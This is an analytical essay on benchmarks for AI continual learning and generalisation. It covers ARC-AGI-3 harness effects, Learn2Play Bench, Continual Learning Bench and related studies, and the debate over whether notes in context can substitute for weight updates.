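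Models that do well on the older puzzles can still do badly at the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.82%. A puzzle provides all its evidence at the start, but in a game the player has to decide what to try and then remember what happened.

The companies also had six months to prepare between the release and Astra's result. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that training on imitations of the benchmark's games could raise scores without making a model better at anything else, and ARC Prize can't inspect what a company trains on. We don't know whether any company trained on such games. But all of them have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since March, so the benchmark no longer meets Chollet's condition of being new to the developers.

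### What the harness changed

On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% on the same private games in a different harness. OpenAI had found the cause of such differences in July, while looking into Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes accompanying them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

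OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply. He rejects software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize has good reason to reject special software, because it can give a model some of the designers' understanding of a game. This happened in one of ARC Prize's trials, where Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without help and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

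ARC Prize now reports two conditions. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's scores on the private games depended heavily on which one it had, and on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Standard, % | Provider Adapter, % |
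|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The model and the games were the same in both columns, so most of Astra's failures in the Standard harness can't have happened because it was unable to work out the rules. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, so the adapter didn't improve results by letting the model think more. Astra in September looked much like Alder, the invented system that learned well but lost much of what it had learned. Someone who saw only the 62.7% figure could have blamed weak reasoning for a fault in memory management.

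The 36 points at maximum effort still shouldn't all be called a retention gap, because the adapter changes two things at once. It also resembles the conditions in which OpenAI trains its models, so unfamiliarity with the Standard harness may have contributed. With no reasoning effort (the bottom row of the table), Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter added over 60 points. Compaction and a fuller record of the game probably explain most of that gain. In the Standard harness, no effort also beat low effort by a wide margin, perhaps because a model that doesn't think privately writes more of its thinking in its notes, where the harness keeps it. ARC Prize could test these explanations by reading the notes and switching on one setting at a time.

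Deciding what to write down also takes intelligence. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" records a sequence of changes to two moving parts. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with such notes alone. Models have quickly become better at this, with the score in the Standard harness rising from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% within two months.

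Better memory didn't make an earlier model equal to Astra either. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol still scored only 38.3% in OpenAI's test, which used the easier public games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that mixes an improvement in the model with a change of harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness. That would mean the older model needed only better software, but a vendor's own score is weak evidence, especially if it comes from public games whose solutions are available.

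ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after they learned to finish the games. But at maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The leading models now tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people, which suggests that the harder part of these games for them is working out the rules.

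### Getting better over several attempts

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system does on its first encounter with a game, while Learn2Play Bench, from October 2026, measures whether it improves when it plays again. Ten of Learn2Play Bench's 20 text games stay the same between attempts, and the other ten change their characters, objects or layout but keep the same rule. Each system plays the five hardest games ten times in a row and the rest five times. It repeats the whole process from scratch for a total of three separate trials. The five hardest games count for half of the total score.

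Li and colleagues report the peak, which is the best score in a trial, and the mean over all attempts. They also report the learning gain, which compares the last few attempts with the first few:

$$\text{LG} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_t - \sum_{t=1}^{k} y_t\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the average score on attempt $t$ and $T$ is the number of attempts. The measure compares the first two attempts with the last two ($k = 2$) for the shorter games, and the first three with the last three for the longer ones. This measure differs from the gain defined earlier, which compares the same system with and without its retained experience.

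The study tested eleven models in the same harness, OpenCode, and had college students play the same games. Some of the results are:

| | Peak | Mean | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best human record for each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best three human records | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
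| Best five human records | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

The best human records have a higher peak than any of the models, but Li and colleagues chose those records for their peaks. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the top row for humans uses only the student with the highest peak, who may be different for each game. If the students' peaks followed a bell curve, the best of 25 would be about two standard deviations above the average. Even if the students were all equally good and differed only by luck, the best record would look impressive. The models' peaks, however, are averages over three trials. It would be fairer to compare the best of 25 students with the best of 25 runs by a model.

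Selecting the humans by their peak scores probably raises their means and learning gains too, because someone who reaches a very high score has usually improved a lot. Opus 5.5 still had a higher mean than the selected humans and a similar learning gain. Peaks and means both fall as the group widens from one record to five, so the average student was probably well behind Opus 5.5. The study shows that the best of a group of students can still find better strategies than the models, but it gives no reason to think that people in general learn these games faster.

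Other runs show that the models' improvement came from experience. When the models forgot everything between attempts, the learning gain was −5.1 for Opus 5 and 0.3 for Kimi K3. With the complete history of earlier attempts in the context, the gains rose to 11.4 and 16.9. In OpenCode, where it could consult its records at any time and run calculations, Opus 5 gained 21.3. A system that remembers nothing can't learn to play worse, so the −5.1 presumably came from chance or from later versions of a game being harder. Because such effects can apparently shift the gain by about five points, the 1.4-point gap between Opus 5.5 and the best human records is too small to mean much.

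The harness also changed how the models compared with humans. GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. Opus 5 in Claude Code peaked at 81.8, higher than Opus 5.5 in OpenCode and less than three points below the best human records.

### Knowing a rule and using it

Some agents learned the rules and still played badly. The Opus 5 agent at the haunted inn, for example, left a later guest without a safe room. On its next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest choices, which required no new rule. Experience had improved its planning, so an application gap measured on the first attempt might have been much smaller on the second.

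Another failure was to stop exploring. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one Opus 5 run concluded after several failures that it couldn't make more valuable gems, and kept repeating recipes that worked. The best three human players varied their play more. In the games that stayed the same, the average similarity between their consecutive sequences of actions was 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the agents. After a worse attempt, they set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. These three had the highest peak scores of the human players, so the figures may reflect how strong players behave more than how people in general do. The agents did better in games with long calculations, where some of the students gave up testing their ideas.

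The ten changing games offer the most direct test of generalisation. Li and colleagues compared how fast agents improved when a game stayed the same and when its surface changed. Opus 5 gained 4.10 points per attempt on the unchanged games and 3.51 on the changed ones. Claude Sonnet 5 gained more on the unchanged games, 4.90, but only 2.23 on the changed ones. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences again.

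Both models had the same harness and the same way of storing their experience. Better storage alone wouldn't have helped Sonnet 5 much, because it stored what had worked without identifying why. But the harness can still affect the results. When the surface changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell by about half in OpenCode but didn't fall in Codex. Someone who tested Sol only in OpenCode would have concluded that it generalised poorly.

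A robot test from November follows a similar plan in a more realistic setting. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave each model five practice runs at a household or industrial task with a simulated robot and let it save instructions. The company then changed the room layout and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, mainly because the robots were bad at gripping things. A tester would have to run the same tasks without the practice to find out how much it helped.

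### What is left of the two claims

Tests now show that language models can learn from experience. Several of them improve over a few attempts at a game with hidden rules, and stop improving when the tester removes their memory. This fits Patel's remark that a model picks up his taste within a session. His complaint is about what happens over months of work, which none of these games tests. The models also kept their experience in the context or in saved files while their weights stayed the same, so the results can't show whether a model could learn just as well by changing its weights.

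The claim that models can't generalise has lost more support. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that a model's reasoning was tied to its knowledge of a field in a way that human reasoning isn't. By September, Astra was finding the rules of games designed to require no such knowledge, in fewer actions than most of the people who succeeded. The simplest explanation is that the best models have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules.

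The other possible explanation is practice on similar games. ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench both use games that respond the same way every time, and a company can copy such games by the thousand. Patel calls this kind of task grindable, so his theory would predict rapid progress on these games and much slower progress in running a business. Sutskever's comparison between models and people also includes the huge amount of training before the first move, which neither benchmark counts.

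The transfer distance in these tests is also quite short. When the player gets a new boss in the same office, the goal is still to get promoted, by the same rule and with the same kinds of action. Sonnet 5 had trouble even with that, so generalisation is still a clear, measurable weakness in the weaker models. These games no longer reveal much of a weakness in the strongest models, and testers who want to find one will have to make the second task less like the first.

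## Testing whether experience carries over from one task to the next

At work, one task is often quite unlike the next, and what carries over is knowledge of the workplace, such as where the files are and which figures to distrust. Testing whether a model carries over this knowledge requires a series of different tasks in one setting. As *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) points out, it also requires a way to separate learning from ability.

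Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, led the work on Continual Learning Bench, which Snorkel AI and two American universities released in June 2026. It contains 301 tasks in six series. In one series, the agent fixes bugs in two software projects. In the others, it maps radio transmitters, estimates how long patients with a fictional disease will survive, answers questions about a database, plays poker and forecasts furniture sales.

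### Tasks that reward experience

A series of tasks has to meet three criteria to get into the benchmark. It must have headroom, so that systems start well below the best possible score because they lack knowledge that training couldn't have given them. Its tasks must share some hidden structure that is useful in later tasks, such as an opponent's habits or the layout of a codebase. And the early tasks must provide evidence of that structure, such as error messages or test results. Questions taken from ordinary benchmarks usually fail these criteria, because their designers made them independent of one another. Two or three experts in each field also checked that the work was realistic and that experience ought to help.

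The database series shows how this works. An agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews, such as how many of the electronics reviews came from verified purchases. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after $q$ queries earns

$$1 - \frac{q}{15}$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing. The database is confusing in realistic ways. The column for verified purchases is called "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. An agent that has learned where things are can answer the question about verified purchases with one query and earn 0.93. A newcomer might need three and earn 0.80.

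After question 20, a migration changes the database. It adds a column with updated prices for electronics products but keeps the old column, so a query that uses the old column still runs and returns a believable but outdated price. The migration also adds "legacy" to the name of one of the musical instruments tables and removes some of its rows. The agent has to detect that some of what it learned is no longer true.

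### How much of the score is learning

Snorkel AI runs every system with its experience of earlier tasks (the stateful run) and without it (the stateless run), and the difference between the two scores is the gain. To compare series with different scoring systems, Snorkel AI divides the gain by the room the system had for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{stateful} - \text{stateless}}{\text{maximum} - \text{stateless}}$$

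If the maximum score is 1.0, a system that averages 0.40 without its experience and 0.55 with it has a normalised gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. A system that rises from 0.80 to 0.95 also gains 0.15, but its normalised gain is 75%.

No system could reach a normalised gain of 100%. A perfect score on the database would require the agent to answer every question without exploring, even the first, when it hasn't seen any tables. In the radio series, the agent reports which channels are in use after each of 90 scans, and the marking includes some channels from the start even though they stay almost silent until scan 60. A normalised gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the system missed three-quarters of what it could have learned. Human scores would better show what is possible, and Snorkel AI is still collecting them for some of the series.

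### What the systems learned

Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its full history left in the context, had the highest normalised gain of the twelve systems, at 25.4%. Claude Opus 4.7, a more expensive model, gained 19.5% in the same arrangement. Their 95% intervals overlap slightly (21.8% to 29.0% for Sonnet, 15.4% to 23.6% for Opus). The intervals are also too narrow, because they reflect variation among five stateful runs but not among stateless runs, of which each system had only one. Sonnet may well have learned more than Opus, but confirming that would take more stateless runs.

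The averages also hide a great deal. Snorkel AI's published totals for each series give these normalised gains, in per cent:

| | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, own notes | Opus 4.7, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 71 | 75 | 61 |
| Database | 25 | 11 | 28 |
| Radio transmitters | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Software bugs | 23 | 8 | 15 |
| Patient survival | 7 | 16 | −3 |
| Poker | 3 | −25 | −4 |
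| Average | 25.4 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

The sales series accounts for almost half of Sonnet's average with the full history. Each year, the agent receives the past year's sales from one of three stores and has to forecast demand at all three. The company's data warehouse deletes older records, but a stateful agent keeps its own folder from year to year, so it can fit its forecasts to several years of sales. The stateless agent has only one year of sales from one store. Any agent that kept the files would get much of the gain. Similarly, an agent mapping radio transmitters does better if it remembers the ones that have gone quiet.

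Poker and patient survival depend less on keeping records. In poker, the agent has to work out an opponent's fixed habits from their bets. In the survival series, the agent has to find out what affects survival by combining five studies that measure different things under different names. The gains were small, and for both models with the full history they could have been due to chance. The experts thought these series learnable, but we won't know how learnable until people have tried them. Still, the pattern suggests that the models of early 2026 gained more from keeping facts than from drawing lessons.

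Software for managing memory didn't help much either. With GPT-5.4, leaving the full history in the context produced a normalised gain of 20.1%. Mem0, which stores short memories and looks up the ten most relevant, produced 20.2%. ACE, which keeps a playbook and revises it after each task, produced 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run. Letting the model keep its own notes produced 7.8%. No memory system clearly beat plain context, but Snorkel AI goes a little too far in concluding that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Mem0 tied with plain context, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with notes than with its full history, and condensed notes did slightly better than the full history for one agent in Learn2Play Bench.

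More than half of the difference between Sonnet's results with its notes and with its full history comes from poker. Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it remembered nothing, 340 with its full history and only 115 with its notes. The opponent changes four times during the series. Bluffing is pointless against one type of opponent, who calls every bet, but profitable against another, who folds most weak hands. A note such as "never bluff" could therefore make Sonnet win less after the opponent changes. Something in the notes evidently did harm, but we would have to read them to know whether it was this.

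The official leaderboard combines the scores differently from the paper. Snorkel AI gives Mem0 a gain of 22.4% there, against 18.9% for plain context with the same model, and GPT-5.4's own notes rise from 7.8% to 15.6%. Sonnet with plain context and Sonnet in Claude Code tie for first at 24.1%. The scores for the radio series are the same in both places, so the differences probably come from the averaging method and not from changes to the systems. Any ranking that depends on a few percentage points is therefore unreliable. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, with no Claude Fable model, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

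### When a lesson goes out of date

Snorkel AI also divides the normalised gain into stability, the use of old knowledge after the setting changes, and plasticity, the ability to pick up new knowledge between changes. Let $B$ be the tasks that come first in each new phase of a series, $W$ all the other tasks, and $f_B$ and $f_W$ their shares of the total. If $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_W$ are the average gains on each group, then

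$$\text{normalised gain} = \underbrace{\frac{f_B\,\Delta_B}{\text{maximum} - \text{stateless}}}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{\frac{f_W\,\Delta_W}{\text{maximum} - \text{stateless}}}_{\text{plasticity}}$$

A system facing the first task of a new phase has had no feedback on the new conditions, so it can rely only on what it already knows. Sonnet with its own notes had the most stability, while ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost none. Full history and Claude Code produced the most plasticity.

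A low stability score is poor evidence that a system forgets. If the database series has two phases, one before the migration and one after, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability. They are 5% of the questions, and nobody can have any experience at question 1. If an agent remembers at question 19 what it learned at question 2, that counts as plasticity, although most people would call it memory. The poker series allows a better test, because two of the opponents return, and a system that remembered them should do well from the first few hands after they do.

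The systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Whether this is a failure of intelligence or of memory depends partly on how the system keeps its history. When the full history is in the context, the old price column and any evidence against it are both there, and the system has to work out which to rely on and when to check. Holding on to the mistake is then mainly a failure of reasoning, though a long context full of similar statements may make it worse. When the system works from notes, the cause could be memory instead, because it may have written down the old column and never recorded the new one.

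One of Snorkel AI's examples comes from the survival series. By the fifteenth task, an agent had notes on three earlier studies that measured family history, education and a protein, none of which the new study measured. The agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which depended on the missing measurements. It decided that those 28 belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate, which scored almost nothing. This looks like a failure to see that the old evidence applied, because the agent had seen the relevant variables before and had referred to its notes in an earlier task. But the records Snorkel AI quotes mostly describe the variables. If the notes contained little about how each variable affected survival, even a good reasoner would have struggled.

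Another agent revised a forecast too readily. It predicted that a New York shop would sell about 230 king-size bed frames a year for five years. When its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it concluded that this forecast was too low and next predicted sales rising from 321 to 580. The score covered 75 forecasts, so a drop of 0.009 was little evidence about bed frames. Better memory would not fix this, since the agent remembered its last result and read too much into it.

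A tester could find out what goes wrong after the migration by running questions 21 to 40 in three ways: with the old history, with no history, and with the old history plus a plain statement of what has changed. If the system does better with no history, its old beliefs are hurting its performance. If the statement solves the problem, the system can use a correction but has trouble discovering that it needs one. If it still queries the old price column after reading the statement, it has an application gap. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes another benchmark, ImprintBench, which tests both whether systems memorise new facts and whether they update stale beliefs.

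### Longer sequences without a control

In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks from their own lines of work, from finance to chip design. Each task has five assignments. The agent has to pass each one to reach the next, and the later assignments use results from the earlier ones. In one task, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes the team is missing, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security and finally writes a notice for customers. The agent goes through all 120 tasks in order and can keep notes and skills throughout, while its weights stay fixed.

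The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). It had two attempts at each level and, if the first failed, received a hint about which part of the work was wrong. With one attempt and no hint, it passed 42.2%. The second attempt raised the pass rate for 16 of the 17 systems, and the median gain across all 17 was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved most, from 27.0% to 40.2%.

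These figures sound like a verdict on continual learning, but they could come from a system that learned nothing. Suppose a system passes any level it reaches with probability $p$. A level counts as failed if the system never reaches it, so the expected share of levels passed is

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}$$

and the share of ladders finished is $p^5$. With $p = 0.75$, that is 45.8% of levels and 23.7% of ladders, very close to the results for Opus 5. The low share of finished ladders follows from having to pass five times in a row.

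Opus 5 may still have learned a lot. The average checklist grows from 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth, and an agent must satisfy every item to pass, so a steady pass rate might mean that learning offset the added difficulty. But the ladders on which an agent reaches the fifth level are probably the ones that suit it best, which could also keep the pass rate steady. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects without a matched stateless run, in which the agent returns to its initial state before each ladder.

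Their software already supports a better test, because a tester can start an agent at any level with the files that the earlier levels should have produced. She could give one agent the third assignment of the processor ladder with a correct list of bug fixes, and compare it with another that had worked through the first two assignments and received the same list. Any difference would then come from experience rather than from having the right files.

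Scores on the exam do depend on the harness, the program that runs the agent. Zhao and colleagues ran six models in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With two attempts, the models completed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory may explain part of the gap, but so may better handling of files or tools. A stateless run in each harness would again help to separate these explanations.

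The marking also adds some uncertainty. An AI marker agreed with human markers on 96.9% of checklist items, but a typical checklist has 27 items. If the marker's mistakes were independent, it would make at least one on over half of such checklists, and one mistake is enough to fail a good piece of work.

The simulated business in *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness. An agent runs a vending business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished one version with a profit of $495, although its running profit averaged −$10 over the year because it recovered late. Slow learning might produce this pattern, but so might early purchases that took months to sell. Cheng and colleagues didn't run the business with an agent that forgot its past, so the profits measure how well an agent manages the business more than how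 much it learns.

### Faster starts and similar finishes

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, used a proper control and also looked at when experience helps. It gave five agents short series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind some data. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem to write programs, run experiments and submit any number of solutions before choosing one. In the stateful run, the agent kept the same session and files from one problem to the next, while in the stateless run it started each problem with a new session and an empty folder.

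Qin and colleagues compared the agents' initial solutions, their final choices and the speed of their search. For speed, they took the best score the agent had reached by each moment and averaged it over the time allowed:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{j:\,t_j \le t} r_j \, dt$$

Here $B$ is the time allowed and $r_j$ is the score of the solution submitted at time $t_j$. Suppose one agent submits a solution worth 0.8 after 5 minutes and another submits an equally good one after 15 minutes. If neither improves on it, they score 0.67 and 0.40 for speed, although they finish level. These are the average gains from keeping experience, in points out of 100:

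| | Final score without experience | Gain in final score | Gain in initial solution | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 |

All five agents searched faster with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with a clearly better result. Averaged over the agents, the advantage was 24 points after a quarter of the time and 1.2 points at the end. Most of the advantage came from the start of the search. Kimi K3, for example, had a working solution 9 minutes sooner, out of a total of 30, when it kept its experience. Once Qin and colleagues adjusted for when the first solution arrived and how good it was, none of the agents had any advantage left, so there was no sign that experience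 made them better at improving a solution they already had.

Opus 5 and Sol may have gained little by the end because they had little room to improve, but GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 had almost as much room as Sonnet and hardly improved. Small differences are also unreliable because most of the comparisons come from a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated Sol's runs three times, its gain in speed varied by as much as 7.1 points, more than the gain they report.

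They also tried to separate the effect of what the experience contained from the effect of having any experience at all. After each forecasting problem about energy, the agent wrote cards summarising what it had learned. It then started the next problem in a new session with its own cards, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. For three of the four agents tested, relevant cards led to initial solutions 2.6 to 5.9 points better than unrelated cards did, but slowed the search that followed. Both effects were reversed for Sonnet. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as relevant ones. At least part of what looks like learning may therefore come from being reminded to work carefully.

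Relevant cards sometimes did harm. Sonnet's cards from one problem were so specific that it kept using a weaker type of forecasting model on the next. In *AgentCL*, a benchmark from June 2026, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues expect a continual learner to avoid interference from irrelevant experience as well as to improve. According to Qin and colleagues, AgentCL uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, and tests whether an agent can combine what it learned in separate tasks. Controlling the sequence helps testers tell harmful experience from useless experience, because they know which earlier tasks are relevant.

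### Learning from solved examples

The other parts of AhaBench, which appeared in September, do have controls. In one part, the agent reads the start of a strange story and asks a host up to 20 questions to find out what happened. After each story it sees the official solution, a model set of questions and its own score. Cheng and colleagues compared how well the agent did on a story after six others with how well it did on the same story without preparation. One story involves a failed rescue and an object that somebody has mistaken for something else. An agent that had read its solution might learn to ask early in the next story whether things are what they seem.

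Qwen 3.6 Plus improved by 12.6 points out of 100, from 24.5 to 37.1. The other four models' scores changed by between −3.8 and +5.9 points, which could all be chance, since there were only seven stories. Qwen may have learned from the records of earlier stories how complete an explanation the marker expects, rather than how to ask better questions. Incomplete explanations were the main reason models lost points when they had no hints. Giving Qwen solved puzzles of another kind, marked in the same way, would show how much of the gain came from learning the marking.

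Another part of AhaBench tests what an example has to contain before a model can reuse it. The agent tries a mathematical problem that calls for a program, and then learns the answer. In one condition it also gets an explanation and working code. It then has to solve the same kind of problem with different inputs. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems after seeing the code and 6% after seeing only the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34% respectively, and DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking solved 90% and none. An answer alone contains very little information about the method, so these differences reflect the difficulty of the problems more than poor learning by the models. But they show that models can make excellent use of experience that already contains the procedure. On the problems that GPT-5.4 answered in every condition, it got 57% right with no example, 74% after seeing an answer and 96% after seeing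 the code.

The other controlled tests gave similar results. In Continual Learning Bench, the largest gains came from series in which old data or known locations were directly useful. In the machine-learning problems, agents that kept their sessions could reuse their programs, and their advantage came at the start, when such programs help most. Gains were smaller and less consistent when the agent had to work out a general lesson, such as what an opponent's betting reveals or how to question a witness. Across the tests, the stronger model also didn't always learn more. Sonnet 4.6 gained more than a more expensive Claude model in both studies that included it.

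Patel is therefore right that resetting a system after every task wastes something useful. But plain context already preserves nearly everything that happened in these series, and the agents still missed lessons it contained, which better storage wouldn't have fixed. However, most of the evidence comes from models released in the first half of 2026, and the newer Opus 5 did carry lessons from one boss to another in Learn2Play Bench. The series are also short, at most 120 hands of poker or 90 radio scans, and months of work would produce far more history than a context can hold.

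## Comparing notes and context with changes to the weights

When the context is full, a system has to condense its history into notes or train it into the weights. People can read, correct and delete notes. With training, the model doesn't have to reread its history, and it might come to understand things it could never learn from notes. If so, notes alone will never be enough for continual learning.

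### How far notes could go

An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens in a working day would fill a two-million-token context in two weeks and go through about 25 million tokens in six months. Notes a hundredth of that length would fit easily, so the case for notes depends on whether the model can pick out the information it will need later.

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write and use notes. A model would write notes after a task and be rewarded for how much they helped on later tasks. Some of the later tasks would be unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes, and long notes would be penalised. The author expects this to improve both writing and reading, but warns that the notes could become too dense for people to follow. The proposal is reasonable, since models often apply notes where they don't belong, such as by putting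 jokes in letters to bank officers, but the author hasn't tested it.

Notes also cost something every time the model reads them. If rereading them adds $c$ to the cost of each task and training costs $T$ once, training becomes cheaper after

$$\frac{T}{c}$$

tasks. At 3 cents a letter and $60 for training, that is 2,000 letters. But the client may change a rule before then, and the company would have to train again, while somebody could correct a note in seconds. Stable knowledge that every task needs is therefore the best candidate for the weights.

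Length is also a problem, because as notes accumulate, more of them resemble one another, and Liu's experiments suggest that similar statements do more harm than neutral text. *Learning, Fast and Slow* also claims that learning in context is quick and takes little compute, but usually can't match the improvement from updating the weights. It proposes using both, with the context adapting quickly and the weights slowly.

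### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks notes will fail for a more basic reason. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he considers a model trained to imitate people who keep learning. Learning changes a person's brain, but the finished model's weights are fixed. Byrnes thinks the model can't reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only the temporary values it computes while reading.

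Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that went beyond the books. Each sentence in them connects one unfamiliar concept with another, so a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is learns nothing from a sentence about row operations. A human student would need weeks to learn the material, and her brain would change throughout. Notes alone wouldn't help much, because if she could send hers back to the day she started, she would understand little of them.

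The argument relies on the fact that a language model processes each token through a fixed sequence of layers. At layer 5, the model can use what layer 4 computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from layer 40. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. If each concept takes several layers, the model may run out of layers before it reaches eigenvectors.

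A commenter replies that models can also write. Each token a model writes is computed through all its layers and then fed back into the first, so a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can carry out up to $T \times L$ steps in sequence. Byrnes answers that whatever the model writes is just another page of the textbook, which it must again understand from scratch. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, notice when one hasn't worked and try another.

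A model choosing from 150,000 possible tokens can convey only about 17 bits ($\log_2 150{,}000$) with each one. But a page of explanation contains hundreds of tokens, and people have taught one another mathematics through writing for centuries. Byrnes would say that those readers' brains could change as they read. Another commenter found his argument convincing, but wondered whether giving the first layer access to the last layer's earlier results would answer it.

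Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes cites how much companies spend on pretraining data and how often models fail in unusual private codebases, but both also fit the view that models need a lot of practice. Tencent's CL-bench is a partial test. GPT-5.1 solved almost none of the tasks without the manuals and nearly a quarter with them, so models can learn some invented systems from context. However, even a fictional legal code consists of familiar things such as contracts and penalties.

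A tester could run a smaller version by training a modest model without any text on one branch of mathematics. She could then compare how the model does with a textbook on that branch in its context (R) and after further training on the same textbook (W). If Byrnes is right, only the further-trained model could build on the new ideas. Lampinen and colleagues found that, for simple facts, putting the material in context usually worked better than fine-tuning, so a result in Byrnes's favour would be striking.

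Even if Byrnes is right, continual learning is still possible by other means. He says that if a program repeatedly gathered data and retrained a model, the learning would come from the program, not from imitation. The commenter also doubts that automating AI research requires many new concepts, since the existing fields are well developed.

### Eight methods in a changing world

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes. It judges its eight methods by two criteria. Write $A_i(j)$ for the score on stage $j$ once the model has trained on stages 1 to $i$, and $A_0(j)$ for the original model's score. With $n$ stages, the criteria are

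$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{\sum_{j<n}\left[A_n(j) - A_j(j)\right]}{n-1}$$

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{\sum_{j>1}\left[A_{j-1}(j) - A_0(j)\right]}{n-1}$$

Backward transfer is negative if later stages damage what the model learned earlier. Forward transfer is positive if earlier stages prepare it for later ones.

One setting had three stages, each with 500 training examples: using software tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, raised the finance score by almost 40% and then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation, a form of weight training explained below, was the only method to finish at or above the original model's score on all three tasks.

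This result is weaker evidence for changing the weights than it appears, because GEPA carried one prompt through all three stages. An ordinary harness would save the finance prompt and load it for finance questions. The marking also gave no credit for correct answers in the wrong format, and each subject required a different format. Some of the apparent forgetting of finance may therefore be due to a prompt that specified biology's format.

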